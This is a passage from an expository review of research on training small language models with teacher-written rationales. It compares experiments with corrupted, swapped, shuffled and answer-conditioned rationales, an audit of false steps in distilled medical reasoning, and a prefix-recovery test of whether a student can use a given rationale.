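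The experiments differ in what they corrupt. A rationale's *content* consists of its statements about the particular problem. Its *form* is what it shares with rationales for other problems, such as the layout, the vocabulary and the way each step builds on the last. Suppose the library question (4 shelves of 12 books, 9 lent out) comes with the text "7 × 6 = 42, and 42 − 5 = 37", followed by the answer 39. This text has the right form but the wrong content, because it belongs to another problem. The text "= 48 − 12 and 9 4 × 48 = 39" has the right numbers in no usable order, so it keeps much of the content but loses the form.

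### Questions about a supplied text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students to answer questions about a supplied passage. They wrote the rationales with fixed rules instead of a teacher model, so a program could check them. Each rationale names the type of question and then quotes the facts that answer it.

One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct rationale gives the type as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect version, Bhambri and colleagues chose a wrong type and a wrong fact. They always followed the rationale with the correct answer, in this case the museum.

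The students were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The datasets were CoTempQA, which has questions like the one about Hasratyan; MARCO, which pairs real Bing searches with web passages; and bAbI, which has simple reading-comprehension puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training, then how often the students' own rationales had the right type and the right facts.

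| Dataset, student | Answers only | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales | Type / facts right after correct rationales | Type / facts right after incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA, Qwen | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 / 79.0 | 20.4 / 56.9 |
| CoTempQA, Llama | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 / 79.4 | 18.8 / 73.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 / 40.6 | 6.9 / 52.5 |
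| MARCO, Llama | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 / 21.4 | 20.0 / 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 61.7 / 24.7 | 17.8 / 0 |
| bAbI, Llama | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 / 24.7 | 3.5 / 0 |

Bhambri and colleagues list as a key finding that students trained on incorrect rationales gave more accurate answers than students trained on correct ones, but this was true in only three of the six comparisons. On CoTempQA, accuracy was higher with incorrect rationales than with correct ones by 11 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama. On bAbI, it was higher by less than a point for Qwen and lower by 8 points for Llama. On MARCO, it was lower by 6 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama.

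These tasks are also a poor test because the students hardly needed rationales. Training on answers alone beat training on correct rationales in four of the six comparisons and practically tied in a fifth. The exception was Qwen on MARCO, which scored 3.4% with answers alone, 26.3% with correct rationales and 20.3% with incorrect ones, so most of the gain didn't depend on the rationales being correct.

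Some of the step scores are puzzling. Students that had supposedly seen only wrong facts in their training rationales still quoted the right facts for 57% to 74% of CoTempQA questions. On MARCO, they did so more often than students trained on correct rationales. Either the scoring gave credit for partial matches, or some of the "incorrect" facts were correct.

In the current version of the paper, Bhambri and colleagues report that correct rationales led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, but they don't define the count. In their error analysis, 57% of Qwen's correct rationales on CoTempQA came before a correct answer, as did 7% on MARCO and 96% on bAbI. For Llama the figures were 48%, 5% and 95%. The 28% figure therefore can't mean that the other 72% of correct rationales led to wrong answers.

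The 28% is more likely the share of all test problems on which the student got both the rationale and the answer right. Qwen's results on CoTempQA are consistent with this reading. Qwen answered 47.1% of the problems wrongly, and 44.3% of those wrong answers followed a correct rationale, so 20.9% of all problems had a correct rationale but a wrong answer. These cases were 42.8% of all its correct rationales, so it wrote correct rationales on about 48.8% of problems. Subtracting the 20.9% leaves about 28%. This is a reconstruction, since the published figures don't agree with each other perfectly. The same calculation gives 2.5% for MARCO and 22.6% for bAbI.

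A share like this can be low simply because the students rarely write a fully correct rationale. On bAbI, Qwen wrote one on only about 24% of problems, so 22.6% is nearly the highest share possible. The standard was also strict, since both the type and the facts had to be right. On CoTempQA, Qwen quoted the right facts on 79% of problems but named the right type on only 47%, so on at least 32% of problems it got only the type wrong.

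On bAbI, answers were about equally accurate whether or not the rationale was correct. On CoTempQA, a correct rationale helped slightly; Qwen answered 57% of questions correctly after a correct rationale and 53% overall. On MARCO, answers after a correct rationale were much less accurate than the rest. Bhambri and colleagues do not explain why.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people, recruited online in the United States, to rate how readable four kinds of rationale were. Each participant saw five questions with a model's answer and its rationale, and rated statements about the rationale on a five-point scale. Each rationale was either DeepSeek-R1's full text, a summary of that text in under 100 words, an explanation written after the answer, or the rule-written version. Kambhampati and colleagues cited this study, in which R1's full text produced the most accurate students but was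 the hardest for people to interpret.

This result concerns length and style more than correctness, but it shows that the best text for training may not be the best text for readers. Rewriting a rationale for readers can also change its answer. In one example, the answer in R1's rationale is that Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau was both Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate while he sat in Canada's House of Commons, which matches the dataset's answer. The later explanation excludes the Senate post, on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers, and includes only the Quebec one. A reader would find this explanation clear, but the reasoning it is meant to explain led to a different answer.

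### Mazes with another maze's rationale

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran the maze experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues later drew on. The student receives a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and must write a legal path, though not necessarily the shortest one.

The rationales are records of the A\* algorithm, which keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. At each step it takes the cell $n$ with the smallest value of

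$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n), \qquad h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It then adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, and repeats until it takes the goal. The record has one entry for each cell that the algorithm adds or takes, with the cell's coordinates and both costs.

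Valmeekam and colleagues made the corrupted training set, which they call "swapped", by keeping every maze with its correct path but reassigning the search records at random. The form of the records is unchanged, but almost none of their content applies to the mazes they are now paired with. One training example might contain maze 4, the record of a search of maze 1, and the correct path through maze 4.

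Most of the students were networks of about 380 million parameters, trained only on 500,000 mazes, starting from random values. Valmeekam and colleagues tested each student on five kinds of maze. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have corridors without loops. Drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves, and random-wall mazes have walls scattered over 30% to 50% of the grid. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 mazes that the student solved.

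| Student and training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New network, trained on Wilson mazes* | | | | | |
| Answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Correct records | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped records | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| *New network, trained on random-wall mazes* | | | | | |
| Correct records | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
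| Swapped records | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| *Pre-trained Qwen3-8B, trained on Wilson mazes* | | | | | |
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct records | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped records | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The new networks trained on Wilson mazes did about as well with swapped records as with correct ones, and those trained on random-wall mazes did much better with swapped records. Of the students trained on random-wall mazes, the one given swapped records solved 95.4% of drunkard's-walk mazes, a type neither had seen in training, while the one given correct records solved 62.1%. The advantage persisted when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start and when they reassigned the records differently. None of the students trained on swapped records ever wrote a valid record.

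Correct records may have had a disadvantage unrelated to their truth. A student that imitates a real search has to write a long, exact record for an unfamiliar maze, and it can make mistakes along the way. A swapped student can write any plausible record and then work out the path from the maze itself. About 31% of the records from the correct-record student trained on random walls contained malformed text, compared with 4.5% from the swapped student.

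Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for Qwen3-8B as largely consistent with this pattern, but the table doesn't support that well. Training on correct records beat training on swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes and 15 on drunkard's-walk mazes. Training on swapped records was also worse than training on answers alone on four of the five, though three of those differences were under two points. They stress that training on swapped records greatly improved on the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes, but so did training on answers alone. They suggest that Qwen may have seen mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format.

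They also mixed correct and swapped records in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped records increased, to 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every record swapped, it rose again to at least the level reached with correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency among the records matters more than correctness. A teacher's rationales are usually a mixture of right and wrong, so removing a minority of bad ones may still help a student, even if it can learn from completely irrelevant text.

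### Arithmetic that takes many steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues reported contrary results. They used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school maths problems together with the exact steps needed to solve each one. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the result of each step is replaced by its remainder on division by 23 and is always between 0 and 22.

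In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The student must find the number of organs in a salt marsh. The solution takes five operations, with arithmetic modulo 23: 18 ilea per manatee, 18 + 3 = 21 manatees per marsh, 21 glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. The problem also gives a number of walruses, which the student should ignore.

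Puduppully and colleagues trained their students, new networks of 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. As in the maze study, some students trained on rationales that belonged to other problems. For other students, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each correct rationale into one unreadable block and left the later sentences alone. The percentages in the table are the share of sentences shuffled. A student that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero is common in these problems.

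| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Correct rationales | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Another problem's rationales | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
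| Correct, computing every quantity | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |

The 81.7% in the first column for rationales from other problems understates the harm they did, because short problems dominate that average. The student correctly answered almost every problem of up to four operations, but only 82% at seven operations, 30% at eleven, and 20% at fifteen. The answer-only student did at least as well at almost every length, so training on these rationales was worse than training on none. Correct rationales raised accuracy on 15-operation problems from 24.7% to 98.8%, and on 23-operation problems from close to the always-zero level to 58.0%.

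Giving each problem a wrong rationale with the same number of operations changed little. The student trained on these rationales scored 19.2% on problems with 15 operations, so the mismatch in length did not cause the poor result.

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences did no measurable harm, although it scrambled about 21% of the tokens and none of the student's rationales passed the checker. This supports Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that useful text need not be readable. But a shuffled block still contains the right names and values for its problem. The student must work out those values to write the block, and can then use them in later sentences. Shuffling more of the text leaves fewer unshuffled steps to build on, and accuracy drops quickly.

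The rationales in the last row of the table are entirely correct but include quantities the question doesn't need. Training on them lowered accuracy at 15 operations but raised it at 23, from 58.0% to 68.7%, and a second training run reached 67.0%. Two runs with the standard rationales differed by ten points at 23 operations, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. Students trained to compute everything may do better at that length because they have practised writing longer solutions.

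**Correct answers with invalid rationales.** Puduppully and colleagues also checked every step written by the student trained on correct rationales. At 15 operations, it wrote a valid rationale with nearly every correct answer. At 23 operations, it gave a correct answer with a valid rationale on 39.7% of all problems, while 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid one. These percentages have different bases, but together they imply the accuracy in the table:

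$$\frac{0.397}{1 - 0.316} \approx 0.58$$

In counts, the student answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems correctly, 1,626 with a valid rationale and 750 with an invalid one.

Nearly half of the 750 contain errors visible in the text alone, such as a capital U where the student had defined only a lowercase u. The errors in the other 384 show up only when a checker compares the text with the problem. Most of these errors happened not to change the answer. In 234 cases a step used the wrong quantity but arrived at the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. Such coincidences are far more common here than they would be in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros.

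Invalid rationales of this kind are mostly derivations that are nearly correct, so they aren't good evidence that the student reached its answers by another route. Validity also predicted quite well whether the answer was correct. At 23 operations, the student answered 94% of problems correctly when its rationale was valid and 32% when it was not. This link is much stronger than the one Bhambri and colleagues found in question answering. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness.

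Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar drop in validity when they tested a student on mazes that needed longer searches than those in training. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on new mazes of familiar length to 16.2% on the longest ones, and the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. The students in both studies had trained only on correct rationales, so correct training text doesn't guarantee correct text on harder problems. Checking a student's rationales on easy problems isn't enough to show that the rest are as good.

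### Wrong numbers and broken order in long rationales

The rationales in these three studies are artificial. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used the kind that developers train on. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write long solutions to maths problems and kept 4,618 that reached the correct answer. They then corrupted these solutions and trained on the corrupted versions.

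Li, Cao and colleagues altered the content of individual steps, by changing digits in the calculations and words typical of reasoning, and the structure of the solutions, by inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps. Errors inside steps had little effect on how well students learned, but changes to the structure had a large effect. A student trained on solutions in which the teacher had reached a wrong answer was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on fully correct solutions.

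Li, Cao and colleagues use "structure" to mean the reflection, checking and backtracking in a long rationale. This is mostly form, but form and content are hard to separate completely. Shuffling the steps also makes some of them rely on results that only appear later, and deleting a step removes its content.

The small dataset helps explain their result. A few thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics, so the student must already have had most of the skills it needed. Training probably taught it to work at length and check its work, which it can learn even from examples with wrong digits. When such a student later solves a problem, it may well write correct digits, because it could already calculate before training. The experiment shows that wrong text can be good training material, but not that a student can do without correct intermediate results when it answers.

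### Why the results differ

The tasks require different amounts of intermediate computation, which explains much of the conflict. Most of Bhambri and colleagues' questions can be answered by looking something up in the passage, which a student can do without writing anything first. The short iGSM problems are similar, and even students trained on rationales from other problems solved them. A 15-operation problem requires a chain of results that each depend on earlier ones, so the student needs somewhere to store them, and a rationale for an unrelated problem does not contain those results.

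The mazes fall in between. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar maze changes the layout within the same grid, whereas a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of calculations. The student also writes its answer to a maze as a path, cell by cell, so it can work out part of the path while answering. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes with no rationale.

The new networks did need more than answers, since they solved only 10% of Wilson mazes without records and 83% with swapped ones. The swapped records may have taught them general facts about grids, such as which cells are neighbours. The extra tokens may also have allowed more computation. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well as a real rationale on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel. Filler doesn't seem to replace a real rationale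 on tasks where each step depends on the previous one. If a network can find a path by working on many parts of a maze at once, that would explain why irrelevant records helped with mazes but failed in iGSM.

The effect of a wrong rationale also depends on how it was corrupted. Swapped rationales are all irrelevant, so a student can learn to write them reliably and then disregard them. A training set that mixes relevant and irrelevant rationales gives the student no consistent rule for when to disregard them, which may be why Valmeekam and colleagues' mixtures did worse than sets of only one kind. In iGSM, light shuffling left the needed values in the text and did no harm. Shuffling the steps of long rationales did harm even though the values were still there, but those students had to learn how to work through a problem, not just a set of results. A finding about one kind of corruption may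 therefore not hold for another.

The source of the text also affects the result. Text written by a program follows a fixed template, so researchers can make every statement in it wrong, whereas changing some digits in a teacher's prose leaves most of its statements intact. Students that already know the language and the subject can often fill in what is missing, which a new network can't do. Teachers' natural mistakes are plausible and probably cluster on hard problems, where the student most needs help. Of the four studies, only the one by Li, Cao and colleagues tested such mistakes, and the teacher's wrong solutions reduced their student's accuracy only a little. But that student probably knew most of the mathematics already. Answer filtering would also have removed those solutions, so the result doesn't show how much developers would gain by removing faulty rationales that end in the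 right answer.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could settle most of this by varying the corruption and the number of steps within one experiment. iGSM is a good starting point because a program can check every step. A teacher model could rewrite each solution in ordinary prose, giving a template version and a natural version of the same steps. Researchers would then train students on each of these texts, always followed by the correct answer:

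| Training text | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | None |
| Correct rationale | Intact | Correct |
| One wrong number, carried through later steps | Intact | Partly wrong |
| Another problem's rationale | Intact | Irrelevant |
| Correct steps in random order | Broken | Mostly correct |
| Dots of the same length | None | None |

Researchers should test both new and pre-trained networks, and train each several times, because a ten-point difference between two identical runs could hide a real effect. They should also vary the proportion of corrupted examples, since a developer is more likely to face 10% bad rationales than 100%. Another training set should contain the teacher's own mistakes, with no artificial corruption. At test time, a program would check each student's output to see whether a student trained on wrong numbers also writes wrong numbers.

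The key measurement is the gap in accuracy between students trained on correct text and students trained on corrupted text, at each number of operations. If the gap stays near zero even on long problems, the correctness of rationales matters only to the people who read them. If the gap is small on short problems and grows with each added step, as the iGSM results suggest, developers should focus on checking rationales for the problems that take the most steps. A correct final answer is also the weakest evidence of correct steps on those problems.

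## Does a correct answer make a rationale a sound training target?

Answer filtering assumes that a rationale is fit to learn from if it reaches the right answer. It therefore assumes both that the rationale's steps are true and that the particular student model can use them. True steps may still be too hard for a small model to continue, or may depend on something the student won't have when answering a new question.

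Even strong models sometimes reach right answers through false steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested the leading models of the time on 32 maths questions that a baseline model had never answered correctly by sound reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to elicit this failure, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary answer filter lets such rationales through.

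### An audit of medical rationales

A correct answer is weaker evidence of a sound rationale in medicine, where the answer to an exam question is one letter and the rationale may contain a dozen medical claims. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 write rationales for MedQA-USMLE, a set of four-option questions from the American medical licensing exam. They kept the rationales that reached the right answer and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them.

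They then compared the rationales Qwen wrote before and after this training, using one rationale for each of 1,273 test questions. A separate model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. It received the question, the correct answer and the step, but not the surrounding steps. They instructed it to ignore tone and confidence. The error rate is the share of wrong steps among those labelled correct or wrong. It excludes uncertain steps, which made up about 9% of the student's steps.

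| Source of the rationales | Accuracy by majority vote | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 74.7% | 7,081 | 3,117 | 30.6% |
| Student after training | 84.4% | 4,058 | 4,113 | 50.3% |
| Student trained by a weaker teacher | 78.8% | 4,749 | 3,312 | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (teacher) | not given | 5,700 | 1,194 | 17.3% |

The vote uses the student's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. By this measure, the training clearly succeeded. The student's confidence also came to match its accuracy more closely. But the error rate rose by nearly 20 points, and hedging words were about as frequent as before, so a reader would have had no extra warning.

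The trained student writes shorter rationales, averaging 7.0 steps instead of 8.8. The number of correct steps per question fell from about 5.6 to 3.2, while the number of wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2.

On the 784 questions where the audited rationale reached the right answer both before and after training, the share of judged steps that were wrong still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers often use one model's rationales to train the next. If they used this student as a teacher and kept only the rationales with correct answers, more than a third of the judged steps in them would be wrong.

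The filter would still remove a lot of bad text. On the 207 questions that the student got wrong both times, the error rate was 49.4% before training and 74.8% after, about twice the rate on the questions it got right. Some of that difference must be because the questions it got wrong were harder. A right answer is therefore evidence about the steps, but in medicine, filtering by answer still leaves many false steps.

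### How far to trust the judge

Kimi-K2.6 makes mistakes too, so Jiang and colleagues had a clinical expert, who did not know which model wrote each step, label 150 steps. Weighted to represent the full set, the expert's labels gave error rates of 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% after training and 2.4% for the teacher. If each source contributed about 50 steps, the 13-point rise, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. The gap between the trained student and its teacher is far too large to be due to chance.

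The expert and the judge roughly agreed about the untrained student, but the judge found about seven times as many errors in the teacher's text as the expert did. Either the judge was too strict with the teacher or the expert was too lenient. With so few steps, it's hard to say which.

Two smaller judges, run on 500 of the questions, also found more errors after training. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% (GLM-4-32B) and from 18.2% to 26.0% (Hunyuan-A13B). But both judges labelled more than half of the steps uncertain. If all those steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points, so their results support little more than the direction of the change. Counting Kimi-K2.6's uncertain steps as correct still leaves an increase of about 18 points.

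Jiang and colleagues also tested whether something other than truth had influenced the main judge:

| Change to the procedure | Error rate before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does not see the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| A model rewrites each student's steps in the other's style | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| The judge labels short runs of sentences instead of steps | 60.1% | 77.5% |

The increase remains after every change, but the error rates themselves vary widely. Splitting the text differently roughly doubles the untrained student's error rate. The 50.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the student's text is false, and the evidence for the increase is much stronger than the evidence for either the starting or the final rate.

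Hiding the answer from the judge did weaken one striking result. When the judge was given the answer, the error rate among steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. Without the answer, it rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. A judge given the correct diagnosis may mark a step as wrong merely for considering another one.

The damage also appeared on questions from other medical sources. On MedMCQA, the student's error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5% after training, but a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this because accuracy barely changed (59.6% before training and 59.4% after).

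### Where the extra accuracy came from

The student could get more questions right while writing more false steps because most of the gain came from questions it could nearly answer already. Jiang and colleagues ranked the options on each question by how many of the untrained student's 64 samples had chosen them. The correct option was second on 196 questions, and training moved it into first on 123 of these. On another 48 questions, none of the samples had chosen the correct option, and training moved it into first on only 7. Training also moved the correct option out of first on 40 of the 951 questions where it had started there.

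Majority voting magnifies small shifts of this kind. Suppose 28 of the 64 samples choose the right option and 31 choose a particular wrong one. If training moves three samples from the wrong option to the right one, the vote becomes correct, although the other 61 answers are unchanged. Over the whole test, the share of samples with the right answer rose by 4.7 points, about half as much as the accuracy of the vote. A student can become slightly more likely to choose the right letter without learning much medicine.

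The error rate rose in every one of these groups, including the questions the student had already been getting right, so the newly rescued questions, which are presumably harder, can't account for the increase.

### Why the steps got worse

Jiang and colleagues think the cause is that an answer letter only weakly constrains a long rationale. A student can rule out an option for the wrong reason, misstate how a drug works and still pick the right letter, because the false claims concern options that were wrong anyway. The student learns the form of an expert's explanation from its training text, including the use of mechanisms and exclusions. On a new question, it has to fill in that form from its own knowledge, and the letter doesn't show whether it has done so correctly.

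If this is right, the false steps need not come from the teacher. Wang and colleagues blamed poor rationales largely on what GPT-3 had made up, but DeepSeek-V3.2's steps were mostly true, and nearly all of them were according to the clinical expert. Its student still wrote as many false steps as true ones. (Jiang and colleagues audited the teacher on the test questions, not on the filtered training text, which was probably cleaner still.)

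The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B with its extended reasoning turned off, provides more evidence. Elsewhere in the study, Qwen3-14B had an error rate of 31.5% before any training. If its error rate was similar when it served as a teacher, it made errors nearly twice as often as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet its student made fewer. The judge Hunyuan-A13B rated the two students equal, so the weaker teacher may not have been better. But no judge found fewer errors in DeepSeek-V3.2's student.

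Fine-tuning may also disturb what the student already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate about related facts it had learned earlier. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. A teacher's rationales could have this effect if they contain medical facts that are new to the student, but Jiang and colleagues did not test for it.

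They did look for the limits of the effect by changing the student and the subject. The table gives accuracy from one answer per question and the error rate according to Kimi-K2.6, both before and after training.

| Student and test | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
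| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

**GSM8K.** GSM8K seems to show a smaller version of the effect found in medicine. If the proposed cause is right, training should do little or no damage here, because a numerical answer ought to constrain the steps of a maths problem much more tightly than a letter constrains a diagnosis. Error rates are far lower than in medicine, but the student's rate rose by about two-thirds of its starting value in both subjects. Jiang and colleagues don't count GSM8K as a repeat of the medical result because the teacher's error rate, 8.8%, was already higher than the untrained student's. That is a fair reason for caution, but the trained student still ended up worse than its teacher,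 as it did in medicine. The judge labelled 13.5% of the trained student's steps uncertain, against 0.7% before training, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 16 percentage points.

The proposed cause explains the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, less well. Its answers are single letters that contain no more information than those in MedQA, yet the steps didn't clearly get worse. The error rate rose by about a point when averaged by question and fell by about half a point when averaged over all steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the rationales being short and closely tied to the answer, and to the student having little room to improve. A simpler reason is that Qwen3-8B has enough knowledge of school science to write true sentences in whatever style it has learned. Because a letter only weakly constrains the rationale, it may do harm only when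 the student's own knowledge is also limited.

**Mistral-7B**, the weakest student, improved on both measures. More than half of its steps were wrong before training, so it had more to gain from the teacher's facts and less to lose. The improvement in its steps is doubtful, though, because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of them after training and almost none before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the final error rate would be about 57%, the same as before training.

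After training, the three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters all had error rates between 45% and 50%, although one had started at 56.5% and the others at about 31%. Among the Qwen students, the larger the student, the lower its error rate after training. Both patterns fit the idea that the final error rate depends mainly on whether the student knows enough to write the kind of text it has learned to imitate, but five students are too few to establish this.

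A low starting level would also help explain a result that seems to contradict the audit. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical reasoning and checked the knowledge in each step against medical textbooks. The share of steps that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. Like Mistral-7B, this student started from a low level. Its steps became less informative, though, as measured by how much each one raised a separate model's confidence in the correct answer. Distillation therefore doesn't always make a student's statements less true, and developers have to measure its effect on their own student.

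### True steps that teach the wrong habit

A rationale can also be a poor target even when nothing in it is false. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of rationales for the same 935 maths problems. The model was given only the problem for one set, while for the other it was also given the correct answer and prompted for reasoning that arrives at it. Both sets passed the same answer filter. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

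On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary rationales scored 95.1%, almost exactly what the model had scored before training, while the copy trained on rationales written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. Cutting the ordinary rationales to the length of the others made no difference, so length did not cause the gap.

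The damage came mostly from rationales that stated the answer early and then justified it. A student that copies this pattern on a new problem has to state an answer before working it out. Lee and colleagues took the 438 rationales that stated the answer in the first fifth of the text and trained a student on them, which scored 64.2%. They then deleted only the line that first stated the answer from each rationale, and a new student trained on the edited set scored 88.8%.

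Showing the model the answer did much less harm than asking it to argue towards that answer. When the prompt contained the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the student scored 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it scored about 94%. This agrees with the study of criminal judgments, in which forward reasoning from a known verdict worked better than backward reasoning. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Those tests resemble the question sets that Wang and colleagues used, so SCOTT may have lost little accuracy there by showing its teacher the answer.

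Filtering rationales by answer can also discard useful text. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on unfiltered rationales did better than students trained only on those with correct answers. A rationale that ends in a mistake may contain many good steps, and the questions a teacher gets wrong are usually the hard ones, so filtering leaves the student with an easier training set. Answer filtering is still a sensible default because it takes almost no effort and, on the medical questions, rationales with correct answers had about half the error rate. However, a correct answer doesn't establish that a rationale is good.

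### Prefix recovery

A filter that looks only at a rationale's text can't determine whether a student can use it, because that also depends on the student. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a direct test called prefix recovery. They give the student the beginning of a solution known to reach the right answer, let it write the rest, and check whether its answer is correct.

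Take the question about Ken's box, with a solution in four short sentences: the box weighs 2 pounds; tripling that gives 6; adding 2 gives 8; doubling that gives 16. If the student sees the first quarter, it has to do all the arithmetic. If it sees three-quarters, it only has to double 8. Li, Guo and colleagues cut each solution after 25%, 50% and 75% of its tokens and let the student finish it four times from each point. The recovery score is the share of the twelve attempts that succeed:

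$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{f} \sum_{k=1}^{4} c_{f,k}$$

The index $f$ runs over the three cuts, $k$ runs over the four attempts from each cut, and $c_{f,k}$ is 1 if that attempt ends in the correct answer and 0 if not. If a student answers Ken's problem correctly in one of the four attempts from the first cut, two from the second and all four from the third, its score is $7/12$, or about 58%.

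Li, Guo and colleagues measured recovery for three Qwen3 students on the same 1,000 solutions. They labeled half the solutions robust and half fragile, based on how well the smallest student had done on them beforehand, and matched the two halves for length.

| Student | All solutions | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
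| 4 billion | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

All 1,000 solutions pass an answer filter, but the smallest student could finish the fragile ones only about half the time, even when given part of the solution. The 4-billion-parameter student could use most of the same solutions. The gap between fragile and robust solutions was largest when the student saw the least text. For the smallest student, it was 66 points after the first quarter of the text and 23 points after three-quarters.

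These numbers are hard to interpret because Li, Guo and colleagues don't report how often each student solves the problems without help. A larger student may finish more solutions because it can solve more of the problems by itself. They also chose the fragile solutions because the smallest student did poorly on them, so its low recovery there is expected. In their analysis, the student's earlier success and the length of the solution together explained about 60% of the variation in recovery. The gain over the student's unaided success rate would better measure what a solution contributes. If a student solves Ken's problem 50% of the time by itself and 58% of the time with a partial solution, the partial solution adds only 8 percentage points.

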